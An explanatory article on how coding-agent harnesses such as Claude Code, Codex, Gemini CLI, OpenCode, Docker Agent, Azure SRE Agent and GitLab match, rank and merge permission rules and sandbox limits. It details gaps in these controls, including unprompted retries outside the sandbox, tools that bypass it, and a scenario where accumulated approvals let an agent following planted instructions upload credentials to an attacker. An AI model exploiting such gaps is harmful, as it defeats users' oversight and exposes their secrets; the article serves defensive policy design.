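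Policy writers can sometimes avoid the problem by moving an action out of the shell and into a tool with clearer arguments. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let the download program `curl` reach only GitHub. The rule specifies `http`, so it doesn't match an ordinary `https` request. Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs and allowing the `WebFetch` tool for github.com, and adding a sandbox's network limits if the restriction must hold. For files, the path rules in OpenAI's *Permissions* apply to the commands that Codex runs in its sandbox, so a rule that denies `.env` files doesn't depend on how the model phrases the command.

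### Strict allow rules and loose deny rules

Because a harness can't be sure what a command will do, Claude Code makes allow rules hard to satisfy and deny rules easy to trigger. Compound commands show the pattern most clearly. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the parts of a command, $A$ the allow rules and $N$ the deny rules. Leaving aside built-in read-only commands, which need no rule,

$$\text{allow rules approve the command} \iff \forall i\ \exists a \in A : a \text{ matches } c_i$$

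$$\text{deny rules block the command} \iff \exists i\ \exists d \in N : d \text{ matches } c_i$$

A command is approved only if every part of it matches an allow rule, and it is blocked if any part matches a deny rule, including a part nested inside a loop or another command.

Claude Code treats symbolic links the same way. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so a request to read one involves two paths. An allow rule applies only if it matches both, and a deny rule applies if it matches either. Suppose a policy allows reading `./project/**` and denies `~/.ssh/**`, where many developers keep their login keys. If a link inside the project points to one of those keys, Claude Code blocks the read. Even without the deny rule, the allow rule wouldn't approve it.

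In Claude Code, an allow rule for `npm test` also matches `NODE_ENV=test npm test`. It doesn't match if the command starts with an environment variable that Claude Code doesn't recognise as safe, because some variables change what a program does. A deny rule matches no matter which variable is set before the command.

Claude Code accepts `*` as a tool name in deny and ask rules, where it matches every tool, but skips an allow rule written as `*` or `B*`. Codex's network rules do the opposite and accept `*` only in allow rules, because the network list already refuses every domain that no rule allows.

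Folder patterns are harder to read. Suppose a project has its own code in `src` and a copy of a third-party library in `vendor`, which also contains a `src` folder.

| Pattern in the project's settings | As an allow rule | As a deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| `Edit(src/**)` | the project's `src` only | both `src` folders |
| `Edit(/src/**)` | the project's `src` only | the project's `src` only |
| `Edit(**/src/**)` | both `src` folders | both `src` folders |

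In the earlier version of Anthropic's page, `Read(src/**)` always meant the `src` folder in the current directory. According to the current version, this is still true for allow rules, but a deny or ask rule covers a `src` folder at any depth.

Each of these choices is sensible by itself, because it errs on the side of safety when the author forgets something. If an author allows `src/**` and forgets the library, the agent has to ask before editing the copy. If the author denies `secrets/**` and forgets a second `secrets` folder deeper in the project, the rule protects that one too.

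People who read or edit the policy can misjudge what a rule matches. A developer who moves `Edit(src/**)` from the deny list to the allow list might expect to reverse its effect exactly, but the agent will still have to ask about the library's copy. Narrowing a deny rule can also remove protection the author meant to keep. `Read(secrets/**)` covers `secrets` folders at any depth, but only patterns with a single folder name work this way. If the author narrows the rule to `Read(secrets/keys/**)`, it covers only that location under the current folder, and a `secrets/keys` folder elsewhere in the project loses its protection.

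Loose matching could also make deny rules look stronger than they are. Someone who tests `Bash(git push *)` will see it catch a push inside a loop or after an unfamiliar variable, and may conclude that it catches every push. Other deny rules match strictly. For example, `Agent(model:opus)` misses the same model under its full name. For folders, people writing rules can avoid the double meaning by using `/src/**` in the project's settings for one `src` folder and `**/src/**` for all of them, since each pattern covers the same files in every type of rule.

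## Which rule wins when several match?

Rules overlap whenever a policy permits something broad and then restricts part of it. If one rule allows every git command and another denies pushes, a push matches both, and the harness needs a way to choose between them. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues call this way of choosing a conflict-resolution method in *Effects of access-control policy conflict-resolution methods on policy-authoring usability* (2009). They wrote about file permissions in Windows, but agent harnesses use the same few methods.

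### The main methods

- **Deny precedence.** Any matching deny rule beats every allow rule.
- **Specificity.** The narrower rule wins. A rule about one file beats a rule about its folder, and a rule about `git push` beats a rule about all of git.
- **Order.** The author puts the rules in a sequence, and position decides. Usually the first matching rule wins, but in some systems the last one does.
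- **Numeric priority.** Each rule has a number, and the matching rule with the highest number wins. This is order written as numbers, so the rules can appear anywhere in the file.
- **Recency.** The newest matching rule wins. Reeder and colleagues point out that this is order too, with a rule's age as its position.

Specificity needs a fallback because two rules can overlap when neither is narrower. The patterns `git * docs` and `git push *` both match `git push origin docs`, but each also matches commands that the other doesn't. In an example from Reeder and colleagues, one rule denies a user called Lance access to a folder, and another gives a group he belongs to access to a spreadsheet inside it. The deny rule is narrower about the person, and the allow rule is narrower about the file. Windows goes by the file, so Lance can open the spreadsheet. Reeder and colleagues propose using specificity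 first and letting the deny rule win when neither rule is more specific, which would keep Lance out. An agent policy can have the same problem if one rule names a subagent and another names a command.

Some systems let policy writers choose the method. In XACML 3.0, OASIS's language for access-control policies, each policy names a "combining algorithm". Deny-overrides is deny precedence. Permit-overrides is the opposite, so one rule that permits a request is enough to allow it. First-applicable uses the first rule that applies. Only-one-applicable, which works on whole policies, returns "Indeterminate" if more than one policy applies to a request. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), an OASIS draft that develops XACML further, keeps deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable. Readers of such a policy need to find which algorithm it names before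 they can tell which rule wins.

Firewalls, which filter network traffic, mostly use the order of their rules to decide which one wins. According to *iptables(8)*, the manual for a Linux firewall tool, the system checks each packet against the rules from the top, and the first rule that accepts or drops the packet decides. If no rule does, the administrator's default applies. The OpenBSD operating system's firewall also reads from top to bottom, but *PF.CONF(5)* specifies that the last matching rule decides, unless an earlier matching rule has the option `quick`, which makes it final. The same list of rules can therefore block a packet in one firewall and let it through in the other.

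### Three rules and four calls

Suppose a developer wants an agent to use git freely but not to push, except to a branch called `docs`. The developer writes three rules:

- R1: allow `git *`
- R2: deny `git push *`
- R3: allow `git push origin docs`

The patterns work as they do in Claude Code, so R1 covers every git command, R2 covers every ordinary push and R3 covers one exact command. The default is deny. The agent makes four calls. `git status` matches R1 only, `git push origin main` matches R1 and R2, and `git push origin docs` matches all three rules. `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, matches none.

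| Method | `git status` | `git push origin main` | `git push origin docs` | `npm publish` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny precedence | runs | refused | refused | refused |
| Specificity | runs | refused | runs | refused |
| First match, in the order R1, R2, R3 | runs | runs | runs | refused |
| First match, in the order R3, R2, R1 | runs | refused | runs | refused |
| Numeric priority, with R1 = 10, R2 = 20, R3 = 30 | runs | refused | runs | refused |
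| Recency, with R1 oldest and R3 newest | runs | refused | runs | refused |
| Allow-only list of subcommands | runs | refused | runs | refused |

The last column never changes, because only the default matters for a call that no rule matches.

In the third row, R1 matches every git command, so the harness never reaches R2 or R3, and the agent can push anywhere despite the rule against pushing. Reversing the order gives the result the developer wanted. Under first match, the six possible orders of the three rules produce three different policies. Three orders allow every push, two refuse every push, and one (R3, R2, R1) allows pushes only to `docs`.

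Recency depends on the order in which the developer added the rules, which their text doesn't show. If the developer had added the same three rules with R1 last, perhaps after repeated refusals, R1 would beat the other two and every push would run.

The allow-only version in the last row replaces the three rules with a list such as `git status *`, `git diff *`, `git add *`, `git commit *` and `git push origin docs`. It makes the right decision on all four calls with no conflicts to resolve. But it refuses `git log` and `git stash` until someone adds them, whereas R1 covers every subcommand, including ones the developer doesn't know about.

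### What a reader has to check

These differences can be written with sets. Let $A_1, \dots, A_m$ be the sets of calls that the allow rules match, and $N_1, \dots, N_n$ the sets that the deny rules match. With a default of deny, an allow-list permits everything that at least one allow rule matches:

$$P_{\text{allow-list}} = \bigcup_i A_i$$

Deny precedence takes the same union and removes whatever any deny rule matches:

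$$P_{\text{deny precedence}} = \bigcup_i A_i \setminus \bigcup_j N_j$$

Under first match, each rule decides only the calls that no earlier rule has matched. If $M_k$ is the set of calls that the rule in position $k$ matches, then

$$P_{\text{first match}} = \bigcup_{k \,:\, \text{rule } k \text{ allows}} \Big( M_k \setminus \bigcup_{j<k} M_j \Big)$$

A rule's position matters only in this last formula. Shuffling the rules of an allow-list or of a policy with deny precedence doesn't change the result, because a union is the same in any order.

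The formulas also show how much of a policy someone must read to be sure about one call. In an allow-list, one matching rule proves that the call runs, so the reader can ignore the rest. Under deny precedence, the reader must find a matching allow rule and also check that no deny rule matches. With the UT Austin instructor's settings, confirming that a command runs means checking it against about twenty deny patterns.

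Under first match, the reader works down from the top until a rule matches. The top rule always applies as written, but the reader can't rely on any other rule without checking every rule above it. Resolving conflicts by specificity takes the most work. Reeder and colleagues describe an algorithm that compares each matching allow rule with each matching deny rule and permits the request if at least one allow rule wins all its comparisons. With three matching allow rules and four matching deny rules, that could take twelve comparisons.

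| Method | To be sure that a call runs | To be sure that a call is refused |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | find one matching rule | check that no rule matches |
| Deny precedence | find one matching allow rule and check every deny rule | find one matching deny rule, or check that no allow rule matches |
| First match | find the first matching rule | find the first matching rule, or check that none matches |
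| Specificity | find an allow rule that beats every matching deny rule | check that no allow rule does |

An allow-list also makes it easiest to list everything the agent may do, because each line is true by itself. If `git status *` is on the list, the agent can run `git status` with any options. In the three-rule policy under deny precedence, R1 isn't true by itself, because the agent can only run git commands other than pushes, and no single line describes that set. The deny rules are still true by themselves, so someone who only wants to know what the policy forbids can read just those. Under first match, a reader can't rely on any rule, allow or deny, without reading the rules above it.

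Editing a policy raises a similar problem. Under all of these methods, a new allow rule can't take permission away and a new deny rule can't grant any. What varies is how much changes. Suppose the developer adds a fourth rule, which allows `git push origin *`:

- Under deny precedence nothing changes, because R2 still matches every push.
- Under specificity the agent can now push to any branch on origin, including main, because the new rule is narrower than R2.
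- Under first match in the order R3, R2, R1, the effect depends on where the developer puts the rule. Above R2, it opens every branch on origin. Below R2, it does nothing.

In iptables, which rule wins can depend on whether the administrator used `-A` or `-I`. `-A` adds a rule at the end of the list, and `-I` adds it at the top unless the administrator gives a position. An exception added with `-A` below the rule that blocks the traffic never applies.

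An ask rule makes a policy stricter if the call used to run without a prompt, but looser if the default used to refuse the call, since the agent can now ask for approval.

The effect of deleting a rule is harder to judge in a layered policy than in an allow-list, where a deletion can only narrow what the agent may do. If the developer deletes R2, R1 covers pushes as well, and the agent can push anywhere under every method. Before deleting a deny rule, a person needs to know which allow rules it limits.

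### Exceptions to a deny rule

Under deny precedence, R3 has no effect. It plainly allows pushes to `docs`, but the harness still blocks them. Anthropic says of Claude Code that an allow rule "can't carve an exception out of a deny rule". Its example is a rule that denies `aws *`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud. That rule blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, even if another rule allows that exact command.

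Reeder and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a user called Jana, who belongs to two groups. One group is allowed to use a file and the other is denied access, and an administrator wants Jana to be able to use it. Windows gives the deny rule precedence here, so adding a rule that allows Jana by name changes nothing. The administrator can delete the group's deny rule, which may give its other members access, or remove Jana from the group, which may change her access to other files.

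The developer with the three git rules has several ways around the problem, all of which involve changing or removing R2.

The simplest option is an allow-only list, without R1 or R2. Any push that the list doesn't allow then waits for a person if the default is to ask, and the harness refuses it if the default is to deny.

The developer could instead narrow R2 so that it denies only `git push origin main`. This lets the agent push to `docs`, but R1 then approves every other push. That includes `git push --force origin main`, which has an extra option in the middle, and `git push origin HEAD:main`, which pushes the current commit to main using different syntax.

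Changing R2 from deny to ask means the developer has to approve every push by hand, including pushes to `docs`. R3 still has no effect, because in Claude Code a matching ask rule causes a prompt even if a narrower allow rule matches the same call.

Claude Code also supports hooks, which are user-defined commands that the harness runs at set moments. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can approve it, refuse it or force a prompt. A hook's approval can't override a deny rule, so the developer would delete R2 and write a hook that refuses pushes to anything but `docs`. The hook's refusal holds even if an allow rule matches, and Anthropic recommends this arrangement for people who want to approve all Bash commands except a few. But part of the policy is now a program, so a reader has to understand its code as well as the rules, and a bug in it may let a forbidden push through.

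File rules in Claude Code have a real exception mechanism. In a list of deny rules, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env`, apart from those called `sample.env`. Order matters here, even though it doesn't matter elsewhere in Claude Code's rules, and if the line with the exclamation mark comes first, it excludes nothing. The mechanism has other limits too:

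- It can't reopen part of a blocked folder. `Read(secrets/**)` followed by `Read(!secrets/public/**)` still blocks `secrets/public`.
- It can't modify a rule that starts at the home folder or another fixed location, so `Read(!~/notes/public/**)` has no effect on `Read(~/notes/**)`.
- It works only on rules from the same settings file or other source.

All three failures leave the file blocked, so they inconvenience the user without weakening security. But a person reading `Read(!secrets/public/**)` would reasonably conclude that the agent can read that folder.

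Claude Code users can install add-ons called mods, and a mod that handles permission checks can also approve a call that a deny rule would block. By default, mods can't do this if an organisation manages the machine's settings or the user is logged in with a Team or Enterprise account.

Deny precedence is worth using if firm prohibitions matter more than exceptions. Reeder and colleagues favour specificity, which they later tested on users, because it lets an administrator change one person's access directly. They argue that no method can always match what the policy author intended, so a good one should make a wrong decision easy to fix. Under specificity, Jana's administrator would only need to add one rule.

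If the most specific rule wins, an agent can keep a permission that a newer rule was meant to revoke. Suppose a developer permanently approved `git push origin main` at a prompt a month ago. Today, after a bad release, the developer adds a rule that denies `git push *`. The old approval is narrower, so it still wins and the agent can push to main. If deny rules took precedence, the new rule would block the push. Approval prompts create narrow allow rules like this all the time, and few people remember every one they have accepted.

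Deny precedence has the opposite weakness. A developer who needs one exception may delete the whole deny rule, and with R1 in place this allows every push. Deny rules therefore work best for actions that nobody expects to approve. If exceptions are likely, an ask rule or a narrower allow rule is more practical.

### How the products choose

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match in that order. It ignores specificity. Codex collects every rule that matches and, according to OpenAI, applies the most restrictive decision. These descriptions sound different but give the same result. If the decisions are ranked so that allow < ask < deny, both products pick the strictest one among the matching rules:

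$$D(c) = \max \{\, d_r : \text{rule } r \text{ matches call } c \,\}$$

The strictest matching rule wins in Claude Code. Claude Code checks deny rules first and applies the first match, so the order in which an author writes the rules doesn't matter.

In Gemini CLI, the matching rule with the highest priority number wins, whatever its decision. Google says the engine checks rules from the highest priority down and stops at the first match. An allow rule can therefore serve as an exception to a deny rule with a lower number.

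In OpenCode, another coding agent, the last matching rule wins, and OpenCode's *Permissions* says to put specific exceptions after the broad rule. Docker's *Permissions* describes a fourth arrangement for Docker Agent, a tool for running agents defined in configuration files. Docker Agent checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules.

The table applies the three git rules to each product, in its ordinary interactive mode and with no other rules of the user's own.

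| Product | `git status` | `git push origin main` | `git push origin docs` | `npm publish` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | runs | refused | refused | asks |
| Codex | runs | refused | refused | sandbox and approval settings decide |
| Gemini CLI, priorities 10, 20 and 30 | runs | refused | runs | asks |
| OpenCode, rules in the order R1, R2, R3 | runs | refused | runs | runs |
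| Docker Agent | runs | refused | refused | asks |

OpenCode runs `npm publish` because every agent starts with a built-in rule that allows all actions. Its documentation states that a call waits for approval if no rule matches it, but the built-in rule matches every call. A developer who wants approval prompts has to add a broad ask rule before the exceptions, as the sample configuration does for shell commands.

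Docker Agent differs from Claude Code only where ask and allow rules overlap. If a policy has an allow rule for `git *` and an ask rule for `git push *`, Claude Code prompts before a push, while Docker Agent runs it without prompting because it checks allow rules before ask rules. Docker advises policy writers who want a prompt to narrow or remove the allow rule. Both products have lists called allow, ask and deny, and both check deny first, so someone who knows one could easily misread a policy for the other.

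An exception also covers more commands in some products than in others. In Claude Code, R3 covers one exact command. Codex and Gemini CLI match the beginning of a command, so in those products R3 also covers `git push origin docs main`, which pushes both branches. Codex would still block that command, because R2 forbids all pushes. In Gemini CLI, where the exception wins, the agent could push to main. A regular expression could rule out anything after `docs`.

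OpenCode tries to offer both exceptions and firm prohibitions. Its ordered rules allow exceptions. After they run, a separate list of policies can change an allow or ask to a deny, but can't change a deny to either. An author can put `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, on that list and leave pushes to the ordered rules. Approvals that users save at a prompt don't override a configured deny either. Readers therefore have to check two lists that work differently.

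The products also have to combine decisions when one line contains several commands. OpenCode applies the last matching rule to each command separately, then uses the strictest result for the whole line. With the three git rules, OpenCode refuses the whole line `git push origin docs && git push origin main`, although the first command would run by itself.

### Gemini CLI's priority tiers

In Gemini CLI, the number an author writes isn't the final priority. Each rule belongs to a tier, according to who supplied it, and the tier counts for more than the number. Google's table lists five tiers:

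| Tier | Base | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | Google, as part of Gemini CLI |
| Extension | 2 | authors of extensions |
| Workspace | 3 | the project, in its own folder |
| User | 4 | the user |
| Admin | 5 | an administrator |

An author gives each rule a priority from 0 to 999, and Gemini CLI calculates:

$$\text{final priority} = \text{tier base} + \frac{\text{priority in the file}}{1000}$$

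If R2 is in the user's own file with a priority of 20, its final priority is 4 + 0.020 = 4.020. The limit of 999 prevents the tiers from overlapping, because a user's rule can reach at most 4.999 and the lowest-priority administrator rule has 5.000.

Google's worked examples don't match this table, except the one for the Default tier. The others give a workspace rule with priority 10 a final priority of 2.010, a user rule with priority 100 a final priority of 3.100, and an administrator's rule with priority 20 a final priority of 4.020. By the table, these should be 3.010, 4.100 and 5.020. Another copy of Google's page has the same mismatch. An apparently older version of the page lists only three tiers, numbered 1 for Default, 2 for User and 3 for Admin. The current examples would be correct if Workspace had been added to that list but Extension had not, so Google probably added the Extension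 tier later without updating the examples.

The error rarely matters, because the Default, Workspace, User and Admin tiers come in the same order either way. But it could mislead someone comparing an extension rule with a workspace rule. An extension rule with priority 100 has a final priority of 2.100, which beats the 2.010 in Google's workspace example but loses to the correct value, 3.010.

That comparison can't currently arise, because the Workspace tier doesn't work. Google warns that Gemini CLI ignores rules in a project's `.gemini/policies` folder. This is a more serious problem than the arithmetic, because a developer who finds a rule there that denies `git push` may believe that it protects the main branch.

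Even with correct priority numbers, a reader has to sort the rules before reading them. Gemini CLI combines every policy file in the user's folder, so the rule that decides a call may not be in the file the reader has open. Some rules also apply only in certain modes. The rule that allows every tool in `yolo` mode is one of Google's defaults, so the formula gives it a final priority below 2, and a user's deny rule should still override it.

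The tiers also let an administrator's allow rule override a user's deny rule, which can't happen under deny precedence. If an administrator allows `git push` and a user denies it, the agent can push. A Gemini CLI user can't be sure that their own deny rule holds without knowing what the administrator has allowed.

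## What is allowed when permissions come from several sources?

When an agent runs `git push`, the employer, the developer and the project may each have a rule about it, and the server that hosts the code makes its own check. Gemini CLI ranks rules by who supplied them. Most other harnesses merge them, and some limits lie outside the rules entirely. In Claude Code, these sources can bear on one call:

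| Source | Who controls it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | the organisation | rules for everyone on the machine |
| User settings | the user | rules for all of that person's projects |
| Project settings | whoever can change the repository | rules for everyone working on the project |
| Session settings | the user | a permission mode and extra rules for one session |
| Saved approvals | the user, by answering prompts | allow rules for one repository |
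| Hooks | whoever adds them | approve or refuse a call, or force a prompt |
| Sandbox | the user, the project or the organisation | limits files and network for shell commands |
| Agent's credential | whoever issues it | determines what an outside service accepts |
| User's own rights | the outside service's administrators | can cap what the agent does for that person |

### One route or several

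These limits combine in two ways, depending on whether they apply to the same route (a means of reaching a resource, such as a shell command or a web-fetch tool).

When several independent limits apply to the same route, an action succeeds only if every limit permits it. Suppose a company has four repositories, site, docs, billing and payroll, and an agent can change them only through `git push`. The harness allows pushes to site, docs and billing. The agent's credential can write to docs, billing and payroll. The hosting service has frozen billing for a release, so it accepts pushes only to the other three. The agent can therefore push only to docs.

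$$\{\text{site, docs, billing}\} \cap \{\text{docs, billing, payroll}\} \cap \{\text{site, docs, payroll}\} = \{\text{docs}\}$$

Each limit permits three repositories, but the agent can push to only one. Someone who reads a single list will overestimate the agent's access.

Across different routes, access adds up. Suppose a policy limits the `WebFetch` tool to example.com but also allows every shell command. The agent can then reach any site with `curl`. In general, if $L_{r,i}$ is the set of resources that limit $i$ permits on route $r$, the agent's effective access is

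$$E = \bigcup_r \bigcap_i L_{r,i}$$

Restricting one route cuts off access to a resource only if no other route reaches it. The table shows this for an internet of four sites: example.com, the npm package registry, github.com and an attacker's site. In the second row, a sandbox limits shell commands to example.com and the registry. In the third, the user also installs a local MCP server and allows its tool for fetching any address.

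| Set-up | `WebFetch` | Shell | MCP tool | Agent can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | example.com | all four | none | all four |
| Sandbox | example.com | example.com, npm | none | example.com, npm |
| Sandbox and MCP server | example.com | example.com, npm | all four | all four |

The third row is possible because Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside its sandbox, with the user's full access. Claude's own file and web tools also run outside it, so the `Read` tool can still open a file that a user has blocked only in the sandbox's settings. A `Read` deny rule covers more, because Claude Code copies it into the sandbox's list of blocked paths. When the sandbox is on, the rule therefore stops both the `Read` tool and sandboxed commands from opening the file.

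### How Claude Code merges rules

For most settings in Claude Code, one file overrides another. If the user's settings turn an option on and the project's settings turn it off, the option is off. Permission rules merge instead. Leaving ask rules aside, if $A_s$ and $N_s$ are the calls that source $s$ allows and denies, the combined rules allow

$$P = \bigcup_s A_s \setminus \bigcup_s N_s$$

A deny rule from any source overrides allow rules from the others. If either the user or the project denies pushes, the agent can't push, even if the other allows it. A command-line option that allows a tool for one session doesn't override either denial.

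Allow rules from different sources add up, which can surprise people who expect the more local file to override the others. If a developer's personal settings allow `npm *` and a project's settings allow only `npm test`, the agent can still run `npm publish` in that project. *Stop asking me* (2026), a guide to Claude Code's permissions, points out that a narrow local allow list doesn't remove a broad allowance in the user's settings. The project needs a deny or ask rule to do that.

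The same applies to organisations. If an administrator allows ten commands, developers can allow others that the administrator hasn't denied. Anthropic's *Settings reference* describes a switch, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, that blocks permission rules from all settings except managed settings. It also hides the "don't ask again" choices in prompts. Deny rules that a user adds for one session still apply, because they can only restrict the agent.

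A repository is a risky source of allow rules, since a developer may have downloaded it from a stranger. Claude Code ignores the allow rules in a project's shared settings until the user accepts a dialog that lists them and asks whether to trust the folder. Deny and ask rules apply immediately. Allow rules in the personal file of saved approvals normally apply without this dialog, but if git tracks the file, Claude Code treats it as part of the repository and holds back its allow rules too. Runs started by a script never show the dialog, so they ignore a project's allow rules unless the user has already trusted that folder.

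Several other settings are easier to tighten than to loosen. Any settings file can stop Claude's file tools from reading outside the working folders. A repository's settings can't lift a block that the user has set, and they can't start a session in `bypassPermissions` mode.

### Where the sandbox changes the rules

In Claude Code, an ask rule for `Bash` normally prompts the user before every shell command. Another setting runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, because the operating system already restricts what they can do. When both are on, the setting overrides the ask rule for most sandboxed commands. Narrower ask rules, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still cause a prompt, and deny rules still block commands. Commands that run outside the sandbox still prompt the user.

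This setting was on by default for anyone using the sandbox until version 2.1.324. It is now off by default, but a repository's settings can turn it on unless the organisation has fixed the value. A repository can therefore remove most of the prompts that an existing sandbox user's own ask rule would have caused. This is an exception, because repositories can generally tighten restrictions but not loosen them.

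The sandbox also resolves some conflicts differently from the permission rules. Anthropic's sample configuration blocks reading the home folder but allows reading the current project, which is usually inside it. Sandboxed commands can read the project because the narrower path applies when read paths overlap. The equivalent permission rules would block the project too, since a deny rule overrides every allow rule.

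An older version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gave a simpler rule, that an allowed read path takes precedence over a denied one. The University of Vermont's guide for staff and students, *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, still gave that version in August 2026. If a user allows a project folder but blocks the `.env` file inside it, sandboxed commands could read the file under the older wording but can't under the current rule.

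According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, deny rules override allow rules for writes in the sandbox. A blocked network domain also stays blocked when an allowed pattern matches it. Reads follow a different rule, so anyone who applies one rule to both reads and writes will get one of them wrong.

| When allow and deny overlap | Permission rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | deny wins | narrower path wins |
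| Writing a file | deny wins | deny wins |
| Reaching a domain | deny wins | deny wins |

Sandbox lists from different settings files also merge, so a developer can reopen part of a folder that the organisation's sandbox settings block. The University of Vermont therefore recommends a managed deny rule for paths that Claude should never touch. That rule stops the `Read` tool, but the sandbox controls whether a script run in the shell can read those paths. Anthropic's documentation implies that a developer could reopen a subfolder for scripts even though the `Read` tool still couldn't open it. An administrator can prevent this with `allowManagedReadPathsOnly`, which ignores read paths allowed by anyone else.

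An allow rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it without the sandbox, and in Manual mode the user normally has to approve the retry. But if an allow rule such as `Bash(curl *)` matches the command, Anthropic treats the rule as approval for the retry too. The command can then run with open network access and no prompt, even if the user wrote the rule assuming the sandbox would limit which sites `curl` could reach. The user can turn off these retries or add an ask rule that covers them.

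### Docker, Azure and GitLab

Docker Agent merges rules from two sources, the user's global settings and the file that defines the agent, which someone else may have written. A deny rule from either source blocks the call. If no rule matches a call, the outcome depends on the safety mode and on whether the harness labels the call safe, destructive or unknown. In `strict` mode, Docker Agent asks about every such call. In `balanced` mode it runs safe calls and asks about the rest, in `restricted` mode it runs safe calls and refuses the rest, and in `autonomous` mode it runs them all.

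If the user has chosen any mode except `strict`, Docker's harness follows that mode instead of ask rules from these files. If an agent's author writes an ask rule for `git push`, a user in `autonomous` mode never sees the prompt, and in `restricted` mode the harness refuses the push without asking. But if the user chose "always ask" for a tool during the session, the prompt appears in every mode.

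Docker says that the default mode set by an agent file's author never overrides a mode the user has chosen, but the author's allow rules take precedence over either mode. If a downloaded agent file allows every shell command, those commands run without a prompt even for a user who selected `strict`, unless the user's own deny rules block them. Docker tells users to review other people's agent files before running them, and its permissions page describes no step like Claude Code's trust dialog.

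Microsoft's SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep services running on the Azure cloud, has three levels of policy. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, administrators write global rules, which can allow, ask or deny. Policies for a custom agent or a single conversation (a thread) can only allow, so they can remove a prompt but can't lift a global deny.

For example, an administrator might set a global ask rule that requires approval for `kubectl apply *`, which changes running services. During an outage, an engineer could allow `kubectl apply -f deploy.yaml` for one conversation, and that command would then run without a prompt because allow rules override ask rules in Azure, the reverse of the order in Claude Code. Any user can add such an allow rule, so administrators can't rely on a global ask rule to guarantee approval. Ask rules also have no effect in the agent's autonomous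 mode, which approves matching calls automatically.

Global deny rules have one exception. If a hook written by an administrator approves a call, the approval overrides every policy, including a global deny. Microsoft logs each override. Hooks in Claude Code cannot override policies this way.

GitLab, which hosts code repositories, lets an administrator choose how project settings combine with the organisation's. This choice appears in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, which covers flows, meaning agent tasks that run on remote machines. Suppose the administrator allows example.com and the npm registry, while a project allows github.com and denies the npm registry. Leaving out the domains that GitLab always permits, and assuming that a denied domain beats an allowed one:

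| Mode | Project's allowed domains | Project's denied domains | Flow can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | added to the administrator's | added to the administrator's | example.com, github.com |
| Strict | ignored | added to the administrator's | example.com |

In strict mode, a project can only narrow the network policy. However, if the sandbox can't start, the flow runs without any network limits. An administrator can require the sandbox, so that the job fails instead of running without limits. GitLab warns that even this can't guarantee isolation if the project supplies its own software image, because the project then controls the program that should create the sandbox.

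GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a separate beta feature that sets each tool to allow, ask or deny, depending on the user's role. A project's setting can match the group's or be stricter, but can't be looser. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. However, according to a newer version of the page, GitLab doesn't enforce these rules for flows that run on its remote build machines. A tool that the group denies in chat may therefore be available to an agent in such a flow, where the sandbox applies instead.

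### Approvals that nobody reviews together

Claude Code saves the shell rules that users accept with "don't ask again" in `settings.local.json`. One answer can save up to five rules, because Claude Code writes a separate rule for each part of a compound command that needs approval. The prompt offers "don't ask again" only if it can show everything that answer would allow. Users can therefore see what each new rule allows when they accept it, but the prompt doesn't show what the rule allows in combination with earlier ones.

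Imagine a developer who uses the sandbox and still approves commands by hand:

1. On Monday, the developer approves `npm test *` permanently while fixing a test.
2. On Wednesday, a command needs to download something from github.com, and the developer chooses "don't ask again". Claude Code saves a `WebFetch` rule for the site, which also opens it to every sandboxed command.
3. On Friday, the developer switches to `acceptEdits` to avoid approving each change to a file.

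Each choice is reasonable, but together they let an agent following planted instructions write a test that reads a file of cloud passwords and uploads it to an attacker's GitHub repository. Editing the test, running it and contacting GitHub no longer need approval, and by default the sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, including credential files. The developer never decided to allow this, and no single rule in the file describes it.

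Saved rules can also be broader than the command that prompted them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries to decide how much of a command to keep. For git it keeps two words, so permanently approving one commit creates the rule `git commit *`. According to its text, the dictionary was generated by a language model.

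There is little evidence on how long these lists grow. *Permission system UX*, an online copy of a user's complaint about Claude Code, reports more than 150 narrow rules after three months of daily use, or between one and two a day. Its solution is to replace them with a few rules, including `Bash(*)`, plus prompts for three dangerous commands. The shorter list is much easier to read, but it changes the default for shell commands from ask to allow. In *Learning In Public*, another developer describes a file with "loads of redundant commands" and asks Claude to clean it up. Two accounts can't show what is typical, and people with tidy lists have little reason to write about them.

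Old approvals can also hold secrets, because a user may approve a command that has a password typed into it. In January 2026, a developer writing on jimchristian-net.pages.dev described finding 37 credentials among saved commands. The security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, for files of saved approvals that developers had published by accident. According to Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), 428 packages contained one, and 33 of those files held credentials. The scan suggests that some developers don't check the file before publishing it, but it doesn't show how many rules people accumulate.

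Approvals that expire would limit the build-up. In Claude Code, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends. Azure's conversation rules apply to only one conversation, and GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* notes that administrators can decide whether users may approve a tool for a whole session. But users then have to approve the same harmless command again, which gives them a reason to write a broad permanent rule instead.

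### Acting on behalf of a user

An agent that works for several people also needs a rule about whose permissions it uses. Suppose the agent's own account can edit the site, docs and billing repositories. Ana can edit docs, billing and payroll, and Ben can edit only docs.

| Rights the agent uses | Working for Ana | Working for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | docs, billing, payroll | docs |
| The agent's | site, docs, billing | site, docs, billing |
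| Only what both have | docs, billing | docs |

If the agent uses Ana's rights, a mistake or a planted instruction could change payroll, even though nobody meant the agent to have access to it. If it uses its own rights, Ben can get around the limits on his account by asking it to edit billing. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more access than its user acts on that user's behalf.

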